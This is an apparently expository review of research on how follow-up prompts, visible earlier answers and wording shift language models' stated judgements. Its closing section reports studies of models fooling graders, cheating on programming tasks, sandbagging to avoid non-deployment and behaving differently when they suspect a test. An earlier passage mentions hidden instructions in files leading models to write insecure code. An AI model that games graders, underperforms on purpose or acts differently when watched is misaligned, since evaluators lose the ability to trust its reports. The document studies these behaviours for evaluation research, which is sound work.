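(The figure of 12 per cent follows from the published averages.) A model picks its answer partly at random, so it sometimes gives a different one when it isn't shown its first, and the hidden column therefore doesn't show changes of mind in the usual sense. When the first answer was shown and no advice opposed it, both models almost always repeated it. Showing the answer also raised the probability they gave to that option, by 0.21 on average for Gemma and 0.14 for GPT-4o, although it contained no new information about geography.

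In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then swapped its answer for the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its own correct answer. It had evidently reprocessed the question rather than simply copying the earlier answer, though it kept a plainly wrong answer in a quarter of the cases.

The researchers then told Gemma that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. This time, seeing the answer made almost no difference. Gemma's final answer differed 33.2 per cent of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3 per cent of the time when it was hidden.

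Carry-over doesn't easily explain this result, because it should occur whoever wrote the text. The result fits a broad version of the consistency route, in which a model keeps to whatever the transcript presents as its own. But a single letter has no tone to carry over, unlike 600 words in praise of Putin. The new message also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which is a reason to disregard its answer.

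The second message in the main experiment partly resembles an acknowledgement prompt, since it tells the model that its "original answer" is visible. But it doesn't ask for agreement, and it says that the model may change the answer.

*Beyond Sycophancy* found that telling a model it had previously given a certain answer could shift it towards that answer, even when the claim was false. The researchers gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, each with a scale from 1 to 7. They then presented each dilemma again with a line such as "Note that your previous answer was 3", using a number that the model had not favoured. They counted a switch if the model now gave this number a higher probability than its original top answer.

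GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 91 per cent of the time when the line attributed it to the model itself, 44 per cent when the line attributed it to the user, and 17 per cent when the line attributed it to another AI. In a follow-up on twenty dilemmas, removing the word "your" from the line cut GPT-4o's rate from 80.6 to 13.3 per cent. Newer models adopted the planted answer much less often when falsely told it was their own, with rates of 12 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

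An acknowledgement prompt that begins "Would you agree that you just freely chose to write" also contains a claim about the model's own past. Lehr and colleagues happened to use it on a model that is unusually responsive to such claims, which makes the consistency explanation more plausible for GPT-4o and less so for its successors. But the models with planted answers had only a number to go on, while GPT-4o already had its whole essay in the transcript, so a reminder had less to add.

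The researchers also tested whether the models would still favour the planted answers when the prompt added an argument for their original view. GPT-4o did so in 26 per cent of the cases where it had earlier adopted the planted answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47 per cent. The researchers compare this to the way people defend a position once they have committed to it. The comparison seems doubtful, because each test was an independent request that restated the planted line, and the model had no record of having adopted the answer. The test shows only that the line sometimes outweighs a counterargument.

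### When a model reviews its own work

A coding assistant may write a change to a program and then review its own change. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied such reviews in ten models. They compared the rating a model gave its work when asked in a follow-up question, just after producing it, with the rating it gave the same work when the user presented it in a new conversation.

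The models were more lenient in the follow-up, particularly towards bad work. In one test, a randomly chosen working piece of code got a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one 99 per cent of the time in a new conversation and 92 per cent of the time in the follow-up. In another test, instructions hidden in the files led the models to write insecure code, and self-review made them up to five times as likely to approve it.

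The leniency mostly shrank or disappeared when the researchers put another model's code in the same place, so the layout of the conversation can't be the whole explanation. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code had little effect. Its ratings usually stayed within half a point, on a ten-point scale, of those for code that the message attributed to another model or to nobody.

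This looks like the opposite of the result for moral dilemmas, where the word "your" made a large difference to GPT-4o. One likely reason is that a model can judge code on its merits, whatever the message claims about who wrote it. A moral dilemma has no correct answer to check, so a claim about what the model said before has more influence.

An essay about a politician lies somewhere between the two. Khullar and colleagues also had models rate the harmfulness of essays that the models had not written. Placing an essay in the model's own turn made three of the ten models more lenient on average and seven harsher, with average shifts ranging from 0.74 points more lenient to 2.42 points harsher.

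These results support a link between a model's own output and its later judgement, but they give little evidence that telling the model it wrote the output strengthens that link. If telling a model "you wrote this" barely changes its rating, an acknowledgement prompt might have little effect too. But Khullar and colleagues told the model this in a new conversation, in place of its real history, while an acknowledgement prompt is added to that history. Their follow-up question was also the measurement itself. They asked for a rating and proposed no answer, so their question was more like the one about Putin than the prompt before that one.

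### Asking whether the model is sure

"Are you sure?" looks more like an acknowledgement prompt, because it is a yes-or-no question about what the model has just said and "yes" is the consistent reply. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked it in their FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?*. They gave ten models of the time seven kinds of classification task, such as spotting logical fallacies, and followed each answer with one of five challenges, all worded so that "yes" would confirm the first answer.

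The models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. GPT-4 was among the steadiest, changing 12.8 per cent of its answers, while Claude 1.3 changed 61.6 per cent.

A model that simply tended to say "yes" would never have changed an answer in this experiment, so the changes must come from the doubt that the question implies. Adding "I don't think so" before "are you sure?" roughly doubled the rate of changed answers, from 27 to 57 per cent. This supports the explanation that the requester's presumed opinion influences the model's answers. An acknowledgement prompt suggests a different opinion, because someone who asks "Would you agree that you freely chose" appears to believe already that the model did.

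The models may also have treated the challenge as evidence that they had made a mistake. Laban and colleagues suggest that people in the training data mostly challenge a model when it is wrong. The models did change wrong answers more often than right ones (30.3 against 10.4 per cent for GPT-4), so the changes weren't random.

To test this idea, the researchers trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on artificial conversations in which the challenged answer was right half the time. The best version lost 3.8 points of accuracy under challenge, compared with 9.5 before the training. All the trained versions apologised in less than 2 per cent of conversations, down from about 61 per cent, yet two of them, trained on a single task, lost more accuracy under challenge than the original model had. A model's remarks about its earlier answer are therefore a poor guide to whether it will stand by that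 answer, which is a problem for anyone who treats GPT-4o's "yes, I chose freely" as a commitment.

Newer models still differ widely in how they respond to being challenged. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then replied "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" Some models gave up correct answers while others kept them, and their accuracy on the original questions didn't explain the difference.

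*Who Flips?* (2026) reports the same kind of variation among seven frontier models that faced counterarguments. How often a model changed its answer depended more on the model itself than on which model had written the counterargument. Models were consistently more likely to change their answers when the counterargument was presented as their own.

### Holding on and giving way

In the table above, GPT-4o almost never departed from its visible earlier answer when the advice was blank, but nearly always did when the advice disagreed. Its tendency to keep its own answer was strong enough to remove random variation but did little to prevent changes under opposing advice.

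Kumaran and colleagues compared the models with an ideal reasoner. Suppose a model gives its first answer a probability of 0.75, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first answer should fall to

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

The model should lose some confidence but keep its answer. But with its first answer hidden, GPT-4o lowered its probabilities by 2.44 times the ideal amount on average. In this example, a drop that large would take the probability from 0.75 to 0.29, and the model would switch answers.

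Gemma usually dropped a hidden first answer if its probability had been below about 0.77, even when the message put the opposing adviser's accuracy at 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss. Supportive advice had close to the ideal effect on both models. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence against simple deference, which should make models overweight supportive advice as well as opposing advice.

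They conclude that a model gives extra weight to its own visible answer and also overreacts to contradiction. These tendencies conflict when someone else disagrees with the model, but reinforce each other when the contradiction appears to be the model's own. This may explain why *Who Flips?* found self-attributed counterarguments so effective. On this account, a model favours text attributed to it, whether that text supports or contradicts its first answer.

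An acknowledgement prompt after a freely chosen essay agrees with what the model has done. If opinions about politicians work like answers about latitude, the prompt should change little, because the model can already see the essay and agreement has only a modest effect. Consistent with this, GPT-4o's essay gap under choice in the pilot was almost the same with and without the prompt.

The effect of the prompt's other half is harder to predict from these experiments. In the no-choice condition, it reminds the model that someone else decided what it would write, which gives the model a reason to disown the essay without calling it wrong. Neither Kumaran and colleagues nor the researchers who used challenges offered a model such a reason. In the pilots about Xi Jinping, however, the largest change was in the no-choice condition.

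The salience route is also untested. Kumaran and colleagues call their finding a "choice-supportive bias", where "choice" means the option the model picked. They didn't vary how free the model was to pick it, so their results can't show whether a reminder of that freedom matters.

### Did the model mean what it appears to have said?

A researcher can also write part of the model's side of the conversation, called prefilling, and then ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed several Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

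Lindsey then took the pattern of activity that represents bread inside the model and added it while the model was reading the sentence, before it replied. With this change, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intended more often and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect.

The model's judgment of its earlier word therefore depended partly on its earlier internal states. This doesn't require a memory outside the transcript, because a model computes an internal state for every word as it reads a conversation and can draw on earlier states when it writes later words. Normally the text determines those states, but Lindsey changed one without changing the text.

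Lindsey's question comes closest to an acknowledgement prompt, because it asks the model to own or disown what it wrote. Unlike "Would you agree", it names both possible answers. But the experiment ended with the model's reply, so it can't show whether a model that has just accepted "bread" as its own would then speak more positively about bread. It therefore doesn't directly favour any of the routes.

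Lindsey stresses that models' introspective abilities are unreliable and that their explanations may be made up. In a related test, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed an artificially added concept only about 20 per cent of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated that test on Qwen and Llama models, which often noticed the interference but named the wrong concept. GPT-4o's statement that it had, or hadn't, chosen freely could be just as unreliable as an account of how it came to write the essay.

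Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, also measured a later answer. They started with 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those on which a model picked the same side in all seven rewordings. In one version, they inserted an earlier turn in which the model seemed to argue for the side it didn't prefer. The user then asked, "If you had to give one final answer, what would you go with?" Finally, they asked the model whether it had written the earlier text, and it had to reply "me" or "not me".

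Going by the published shares, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its real preference in about a third of these conversations, though in most of those it still said it had written the inserted text. In the other two thirds, it went along with a preference it had never had. Either consistency or carry-over can explain this, because the inserted turn was labeled as the model's own and was also full of praise for the option it did not prefer.

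Across models, recognising an inserted text and resisting it were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models more likely to disown it but not consistently more likely to resist it. Resistance was much more likely when the text contradicted the model's preference. A model's later answer may therefore depend mostly on how settled its view of the topic is, and little on who it believes wrote the earlier text. However, the researchers asked about authorship after the final answer. If they had asked first, as an acknowledgement prompt does, the model's claim to have written the text would have been in the transcript and might have affected the answer.

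Wang and colleagues also found that models used some odd clues to decide which outputs were theirs. Given records of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied that nearly any of the attempts were its own, including most of its successes. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident, and removing the tags changed its answers.

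The question can also make models suspect tampering. Warning them that someone might have inserted text helped them spot it, but also led them to disown text that nobody had changed. The prompt in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) goes further by telling the model that there is a 50 per cent chance that researchers wrote the start of its response, and asking whether the opening feels like its own voice. In Orne's terms, such a prompt reveals the hypothesis to the subject. The researchers can still learn something by comparing answers about inserted and unchanged text, since both come with the same hint.

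### How beliefs drift in long conversations

In most of these experiments, the earlier answer is short and the follow-up comes immediately. A model's answers can also change as a conversation grows longer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, researchers asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, let them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 per cent. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with facts, the figure rose to 72.7 per cent.

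Some of these changes may be noise, since GPT-4o gave a different answer to 35 per cent of the latitude questions even when it couldn't see its first answer and received no advice. The debates also mix the influence of a model's own arguments with that of its opponent's, because the transcript accumulates both at the same time.

The reading experiments separate them better, because the models read political works and wrote no arguments of their own. To check whether the shift came from passages about the issues being tested, the researchers blacked out up to 200 of the most relevant sentences for each issue and asked again. Grok 4 still shifted on 83 to 90 per cent of the questions after reading conservative works, much as it had with the full text. Giving the models only the relevant sentences had no consistent effect. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than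 what it says about the issue.

This is evidence for diffuse carry-over. If it also happens in short conversations, removing "highly positive" from an acknowledgement prompt wouldn't remove all carry-over, because the essay would still set the tone. But the essay is in the conversation with or without the prompt. The prompt and a ten-word reply add very little to it, whereas the models in the reading experiments read up to 80,000 words.

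A short exchange could still be enough to change a model's rating of a politician, which is a stated belief. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while choices in practical tasks kept changing as the conversation went on. But the persuading model gave reasons to change position, which an acknowledgement prompt does not.

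## How the wording of the follow-up question matters

In the GPT-4o pilots, Lehr and colleagues used an acknowledgement prompt of fewer than thirty words to thank the model, invite it to agree, make a claim about its choice, describe the essay as highly positive (or negative), and limit the reply to ten words. They never varied these features separately, but other researchers have tested similar features in other prompts.

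| Feature | What it could add | Same under choice and no choice? |
|---|---|---|
| "Would you agree" | A habitual "yes" or "no" | Yes, but the claims are opposite |
| Claim about choice | A hint about the expected answer | No |
| "Highly positive" | Tone that matches the essay | Yes |
| Thanks | A sign that the requester liked the essay | Yes |
| Ten-word limit | A reply without reservations | Yes |

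Features shared by both conditions do not affect the choice interaction unless GPT-4o responds to them differently after an order than after an offer.

### Inviting agreement

People who answer surveys tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, for this bias on nine tasks based on legal texts. A neutral question offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". Other versions named only the first option and asked whether it was right, whether the model agreed with it, or whether the model disagreed with it.

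On the English tasks, GPT-4o chose the second option 37 per cent of the time when the question was neutral. It did not become more agreeable with the other two wordings. It rejected the first option 63 per cent of the time when the question named only that option, and 58 per cent of the time when the question asked whether it agreed.

Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", whatever it means. GPT-4o's answers to the "disagree" version don't support this. In that version, rejecting the first option requires a "yes", and GPT-4o answered "yes" 57 per cent of the time, again well above 37 per cent. It seems to have moved away from the named option rather than towards a particular word. Alternatively, the neutral question may have favoured the first option by always listing it first. On either reading, GPT-4o's "yes, I chose freely" is hard to attribute to a general habit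 of agreeing, although this evidence comes from legal questions, which have right answers, and a question about free choice may not have one.

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models questions without right answers, such as what to name a cat. GPT-4o agreed with "Luna is the better choice, right?" 8 points less often than it said "yes" to "Is Luna the better choice?" But the size of the effect depends on which neutral question is used for comparison. Averaged over all the models, "right?" lowered agreement by 7 points against that question, by 1 point against a question that listed both names, and by 17 points against one that asked whether to go with Luna. So calling "Would you agree" leading means little without saying which wording it is being compared with.

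Parikh also tested the same preference in another form, in which the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice. Agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. The acknowledgement prompt lies between these two forms because it states the researcher's view but puts it inside the question.

A researcher can measure the pull of an answer word by asking the question both ways round. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, did this for moral dilemmas, asking models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Applied to free choice, the two questions could be "Did you choose freely?" and "Were you made to write it?" Let p₁ be the share of "yes" answers to the first and p₂ the share of "no" answers to the second. Both answers mean that the model chose freely. Then

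Stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

Pull towards "yes" = p₁ − p₂

If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.5, the stance and the pull are both 0.4. From the first question alone, the model would have seemed nearly certain.

In Huang's tests of ten recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a combined pull of −0.91, made up of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no pull on this measure, but it leaned by 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order. The pulls were largest on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided. GPT-4o is probably also close to undecided on whether it "freely chose" an essay that the researchers had asked for.

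### Supplying the answer

The prompt supplies the answer and combines several claims in one question, so a "no" could mean that the choice wasn't free, that there was no choice, or that the essay wasn't highly positive. The prompt doesn't strictly presuppose free choice, because GPT-4o can deny it by saying "no".

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) measured how models respond when a follow-up message supplies an answer. They started with a scripted objection from SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give in to users. In it, the user tells the model that it is probably wrong and asks if it is sure. Adding a sentence giving the user's own answer made models adopt that answer between 14 and 49 points more often, depending on the model and the task. The timing and the rest of the message stayed the same, so this is good evidence that naming an answer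 matters in itself. However, the named answer usually contradicted what the model had said, whereas the acknowledgement prompt describes something the transcript at least partly supports.

Models also often accept a false claim that a user takes for granted. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) used questions about some 13,000 claims, with five levels of how strongly the question assumed the claim was true. Models that reason before answering left 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims unchallenged. At the strongest level they left 37 to 70 per cent unchallenged, but the user was then demanding an article supporting the claim, so some of the agreement may only reflect models following that instruction.

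A question is usually a milder hint than a statement or a command. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) added hints in both directions to contested yes-or-no questions and compared how often a model answered "yes". With a confident command, Gemma 3 4B answered "yes" about seven times as often when the hint favoured "yes" as when it favoured "no". With an equally confident question, the ratio was about 1.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to go against confident hints. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped in some cases and made others worse, so a request for "true perceptions", like the one in the main GPT-4o study, may not cancel a hint.

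### The tone of the prompt

The phrase "highly positive" gives GPT-4o no new information, since the essay is already in the context window, but redundant wording can still affect a model's answers. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) described the same options by lives saved or by lives lost, and the wording shifted the choices of two of the six models by 28 to 66 points. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models chose one option 4.3 per cent of the time under one description of a voting problem and 68.8 per cent under a logically equivalent one.

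These experiments reworded the decision itself, whereas "highly positive" describes an essay the model has already written. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites a closer parallel from earlier work, which found that the sentiment of irrelevant context can influence what a model says. If that applies here, the phrase adds to the essay's own effect on later answers.

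The thanks probably have little effect. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared five levels of politeness over 22,500 prompts and replies and found that the effects depended on the model and the language, with GPT fairly robust to a hostile tone. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 88.5 per cent of 570 questions correctly when the prompt was very polite and 88.6 per cent when it was sycophantic. These studies measured quality and accuracy, which might hold steady while opinions shift. But the main GPT-4o study also thanked the model after its essay, so thanks alone wouldn't make the pilots differ from it.

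### Ten words or fewer

The acknowledgement prompt limits the reply to ten words, which encourages a plain "yes" or "no". A fair answer might be that GPT-4o was free to choose but that the researchers had made clear which essay they needed, and that doesn't fit within the limit. If later ratings depend on consistency with the reply, an unqualified reply could have more effect than a qualified one.

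Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, showed that a limit on reply length can determine whether a follow-up challenge raises or lowers a model's accuracy. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right", and cut off their replies after a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Qwen3-4B corrected 12 per cent of its wrong answers with a 96-token limit and 43 per cent with a 1,024-token limit. It also abandoned more of its right answers with the longer limit, 14 per cent instead of 8. Overall, the challenge slightly lowered its accuracy with the shorter limit and raised it by 5.7 points with the longer one.

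Lee's models had the ends of their replies cut off, whereas GPT-4o was given its limit in advance and could plan for it. Models also differ in how much they shorten their replies when asked to be brief. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction shortened large models' replies by 60 per cent and small models' by 15 per cent. The position of an instruction can matter too. When Gupta and colleagues moved a formatting instruction from the objection to the original question and changed its wording slightly, one small model gave in to the objection 19 points more often and another 8 points less often on the same questions.

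Short answers are convenient because a program can count them, but free-form answers can be counted too. Huang let models state their moral decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the answers. The classifiers agreed on 99.3 per cent of them. In an acknowledgement experiment, free-form answers would also show which part of the claim a model accepts.

### Noise and bias

Models can be sensitive to details with no bearing on the question. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that prompt formatting alone could change the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another.

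Some sensitivity to wording is random, meaning nobody can predict which way a new wording will push the answers. Averaging over many wordings reduces this noise. Sensitivity is directional when a feature of the wording pushes answers the same way wherever it appears. If only one condition has that feature, its effect looks exactly like an effect of the condition.

The effect of answer order is an example of directional sensitivity. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) asked GPT-4 which of two sets of items was closer to a third. It picked the first option 63 per cent of the time and the label B over the label C 74 per cent of the time, while an unbiased model would have done each 50 per cent of the time. When the first option was labelled B and the question had its usual wording, GPT-4 picked that option 92 per cent of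 the time. Telling it that the order was random didn't help, but averaging over every combination of order and label removed both biases.

Reversing a rating scale can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), the reversal changed the average answers of models simulating survey respondents by about a fifth of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, that would be 1.2 points, more than twice the largest choice interaction on any question in the main GPT-4o study. Lehr and colleagues always printed the scale in the same direction, so a shift of this kind should mostly cancel out when their conditions are compared.

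Models can also respond too little to a change of wording. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few letters or words in each of 30 moral scenarios so that the meaning changed a great deal. In one, a person cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". On a scale from −4 to 4, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Over all the scenarios, the average change was 2.20 points for people and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models fell in between.

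Some of the new scenarios are bizarre (a neighbour paints his dog), and people disagreed widely about them, so the human averages aren't a perfect standard. Cummins and colleagues cite the study to support their argument that models are sensitive to wording, but it mostly found that models can give similar answers to similarly worded scenarios even when the meaning differs. For an acknowledgement prompt, the risk is that a model reacts to the words "choice" and "highly positive" and pays little attention to whether the sentence says it had a choice.

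### Five ways to rewrite the prompt

Rewriting the prompt can show which of its features matter. The table gives five alternative wordings as they would appear in the choice condition after a favourable essay. The last two columns contain invented prompt effects, in points on the 7-point scale. One column shows the effects if GPT-4o responds to any reminder of the choice, and the other shows them if it responds to the answer the question suggests.

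| Version | Question | Any reminder works | The suggested answer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Asks it to agree that it freely chose a highly positive essay | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Open question | "How was it settled which side your essay would take?" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Balanced alternatives | "Did you pick the side of the essay, or did I?" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Denial | "Would you agree that you had no say in writing this highly positive essay?" | 0.2 | −0.3 |
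| No valence word | "Would you agree that you freely chose which essay to write?" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Recall of the topic | "Which leader was your essay about?" | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the no-choice condition, the original question and the version without a valence word would ask GPT-4o to agree that it had no choice, and the denial would claim that it had chosen freely. The open question, the balanced alternatives and the recall question would stay the same, so any prompt effect they produce can't come from a difference in the prompt's text. The balanced question should put "did I" first in half the trials, because Brucks and Toubia found order effects.

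An effect that follows the suggested answer would point to demand. It would be large when the prompt suggests the answer that matches the condition, small when the prompt suggests nothing, and reversed when the prompt suggests the opposite. If a reminder alone is enough, the effect should be about as large with the open and balanced questions as with the original. The prediction for the denial is less certain, because it mentions the choice but also misdescribes it.

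A reversed effect could also come from consistency, if GPT-4o accepts the denial and then rates the politician accordingly. But if GPT-4o replies that it did have a say, and its ratings still follow the researcher's claim, then consistency with its own reply probably isn't the reason.

If the open, balanced and original questions changed later answers by the same amount, that wouldn't rule out all demand effects, because even a neutral question could reveal the hypothesis. The comparison only detects demand effects caused by wording that suggests an answer.

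The version without a valence word tests for carry-over, so the researcher should compare both its essay gaps and its prompt effect with those of the original.

With 50 conversations per cell and a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between the prompt effects of two versions has a standard error of 0.2. A study of this size would reliably detect the invented difference of 0.7 between the original and the denial, but not the difference of 0.3 between the original and the open question. The denial is therefore the most useful version for a small study.

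### Why more conversations are not enough

However many conversations a researcher runs with one wording, the result may not hold for another. If the true prompt effects of different wordings have a standard deviation t, and the researcher tests W wordings with N conversations per cell in total, the standard error of the average prompt effect is

√(t²/W + 8s²/N)

where s is again the standard deviation of ratings within a cell. More conversations reduce only the second term. The table uses s = 0.5 and an invented t of 0.3.

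| Wordings | Conversations per cell | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 50 (5 for each wording) | 0.22 |

Spreading 50 conversations over ten wordings reduces the uncertainty far more than collecting 500 with a single wording. Huang applies the same reasoning to moral dilemmas, basing the margins of error on the 18 dilemmas in each comparison rather than the 1.35 million answers. Braun lists using only one prompt per condition as a limitation.

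Programs such as *QSTN* (2025) can generate paraphrases and reversed answer scales automatically, which makes it easy to test many wordings. But the formula assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of the ways to ask, and automatic paraphrases of a leading question tend to be leading too. Ten paraphrases of "Would you agree that you freely chose" would all suggest the same answer, and averaging the results would give a precise but biased estimate.

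## Questions put to models after safety and welfare tests

AI developers also ask models whether they have just cheated, whether they realised they were in a test, or how they regard their own situation, and treat the replies as evidence. In the essay experiments, the model's "yes" mattered only if it changed the later rating, and effects common to both conditions cancelled out. An evaluator who asks a model whether it broke a rule usually has no second condition to cancel out the effect of the question's wording. If the wording makes "yes" 20 percentage points more likely, the measured rate of admissions is 20 points higher.

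A leading question can also distort whatever the evaluator measures next in the same conversation, just as an acknowledgement prompt can.

### Whether the model broke the rules

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own failures. After the model answers a user, a system message (an instruction that doesn't come from the user) asks for a report on the answer. The model lists every instruction and goal, stated or implied, that the answer should have met, judges whether the answer met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. Another model grades this report, which OpenAI calls a confession, only on honesty. Admitting a violation doesn't lower the reward for the original answer, and an honest admission raises the reward for the confession.

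The request doesn't suggest a verdict, so it is much less leading than "Would you agree that you followed the instructions?" It also comes after the answer, so it can't change the behaviour in question.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong, and these labels could fool a careless grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had failed to meet the word counts.

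OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess when it broke instructions, then tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of all its answers. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be a tenth if it broke them in 44 per cent of its answers, and half if it broke them in 8.8 per cent. OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confess to confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

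*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model should learn to be honest even when the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard programming task honestly and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the tests. Training then favours the trick. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed half the time, but the model can easily point out the trick and the grader can readily confirm it. If an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time, it earns more reward than a false denial.

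OpenAI tested this by training a model with a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures.

The same incentive could teach a model to confess to things it hadn't done, if the grader accepted every admission. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training, and their results give some reassurance. When the model had not misbehaved, it mostly said so or didn't mention the behaviour, and training changed this little. Training also made the model more likely to name a violation plainly when it had committed one.

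The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent, and some of its wrong answers were deliberate. After training, its confessions on this test appeared to get worse. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay under the limit. The model can find a wrong answer in the transcript, but the reason for it may not be there. "Did you freely choose to write this?" is closer to a question about the reason, so the success of confessions only weakly supports trusting GPT-4o's answer.

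Barak and colleagues also don't know yet whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's. If it doesn't, any capable model could produce the same confession by reading the transcript carefully. The confession would still be useful, but the evaluator would have no special reason to ask the model that wrote the answer.

### Whether the model thought it was in a test

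Asking a model about testing raises the possibility of a test even if the model had not considered it. Researchers can partly avoid this by showing a model finished transcripts and asking what they are. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly identified transcripts of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It often identified the tests' precise purpose as well.

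If a model says "yes" when asked after a task whether it was a test, this shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it would have thought of the possibility during the task. A high rate of "yes" also means little unless the researcher asks the same question about ordinary conversations.

| Wording | Says "test" about real tests | Says "test" about ordinary use | Difference |
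|---|---|---|---|
| "Was this a test or ordinary use?" | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| "You knew this was a test, didn't you?" | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

An evaluator who asked only about test conversations would conclude that the leading question had uncovered more awareness, when it had mostly made the model agree more often. The comparison with other conversations works because the researcher knows which ones were tests, but there is no similar record of whether GPT-4o chose freely.

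Evaluators can also measure a model's awareness of being tested without asking about it, for example by counting how often the model brings up testing by itself. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the report a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic wrote that the model did this significantly more than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

A model may also distinguish tests from ordinary use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separates what models represent internally from what they say, and reports that all six of the open models it covers represent the distinction somewhere in their internal activity. Anthropic uses such internal evidence in its safety audits. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude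 Mythos 5.2 contained internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. (Cheema complains that the wording of this result is confusing, and that Anthropic doesn't estimate how awareness changed the model's behaviour.)

A practical reason to avoid asking a model about tests in the middle of one is that mentioning a test can change its behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported giving models a programming task that tempts them to cheat. Some runs began with an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent.

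These results come from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. The line was also a statement given before the task, not a question asked after it. But if one sentence about testing can have this much effect, asking "Do you think this is a test?" could affect everything the model does later in the conversation. An evaluator who wants to continue the task should ask in a separate branch.

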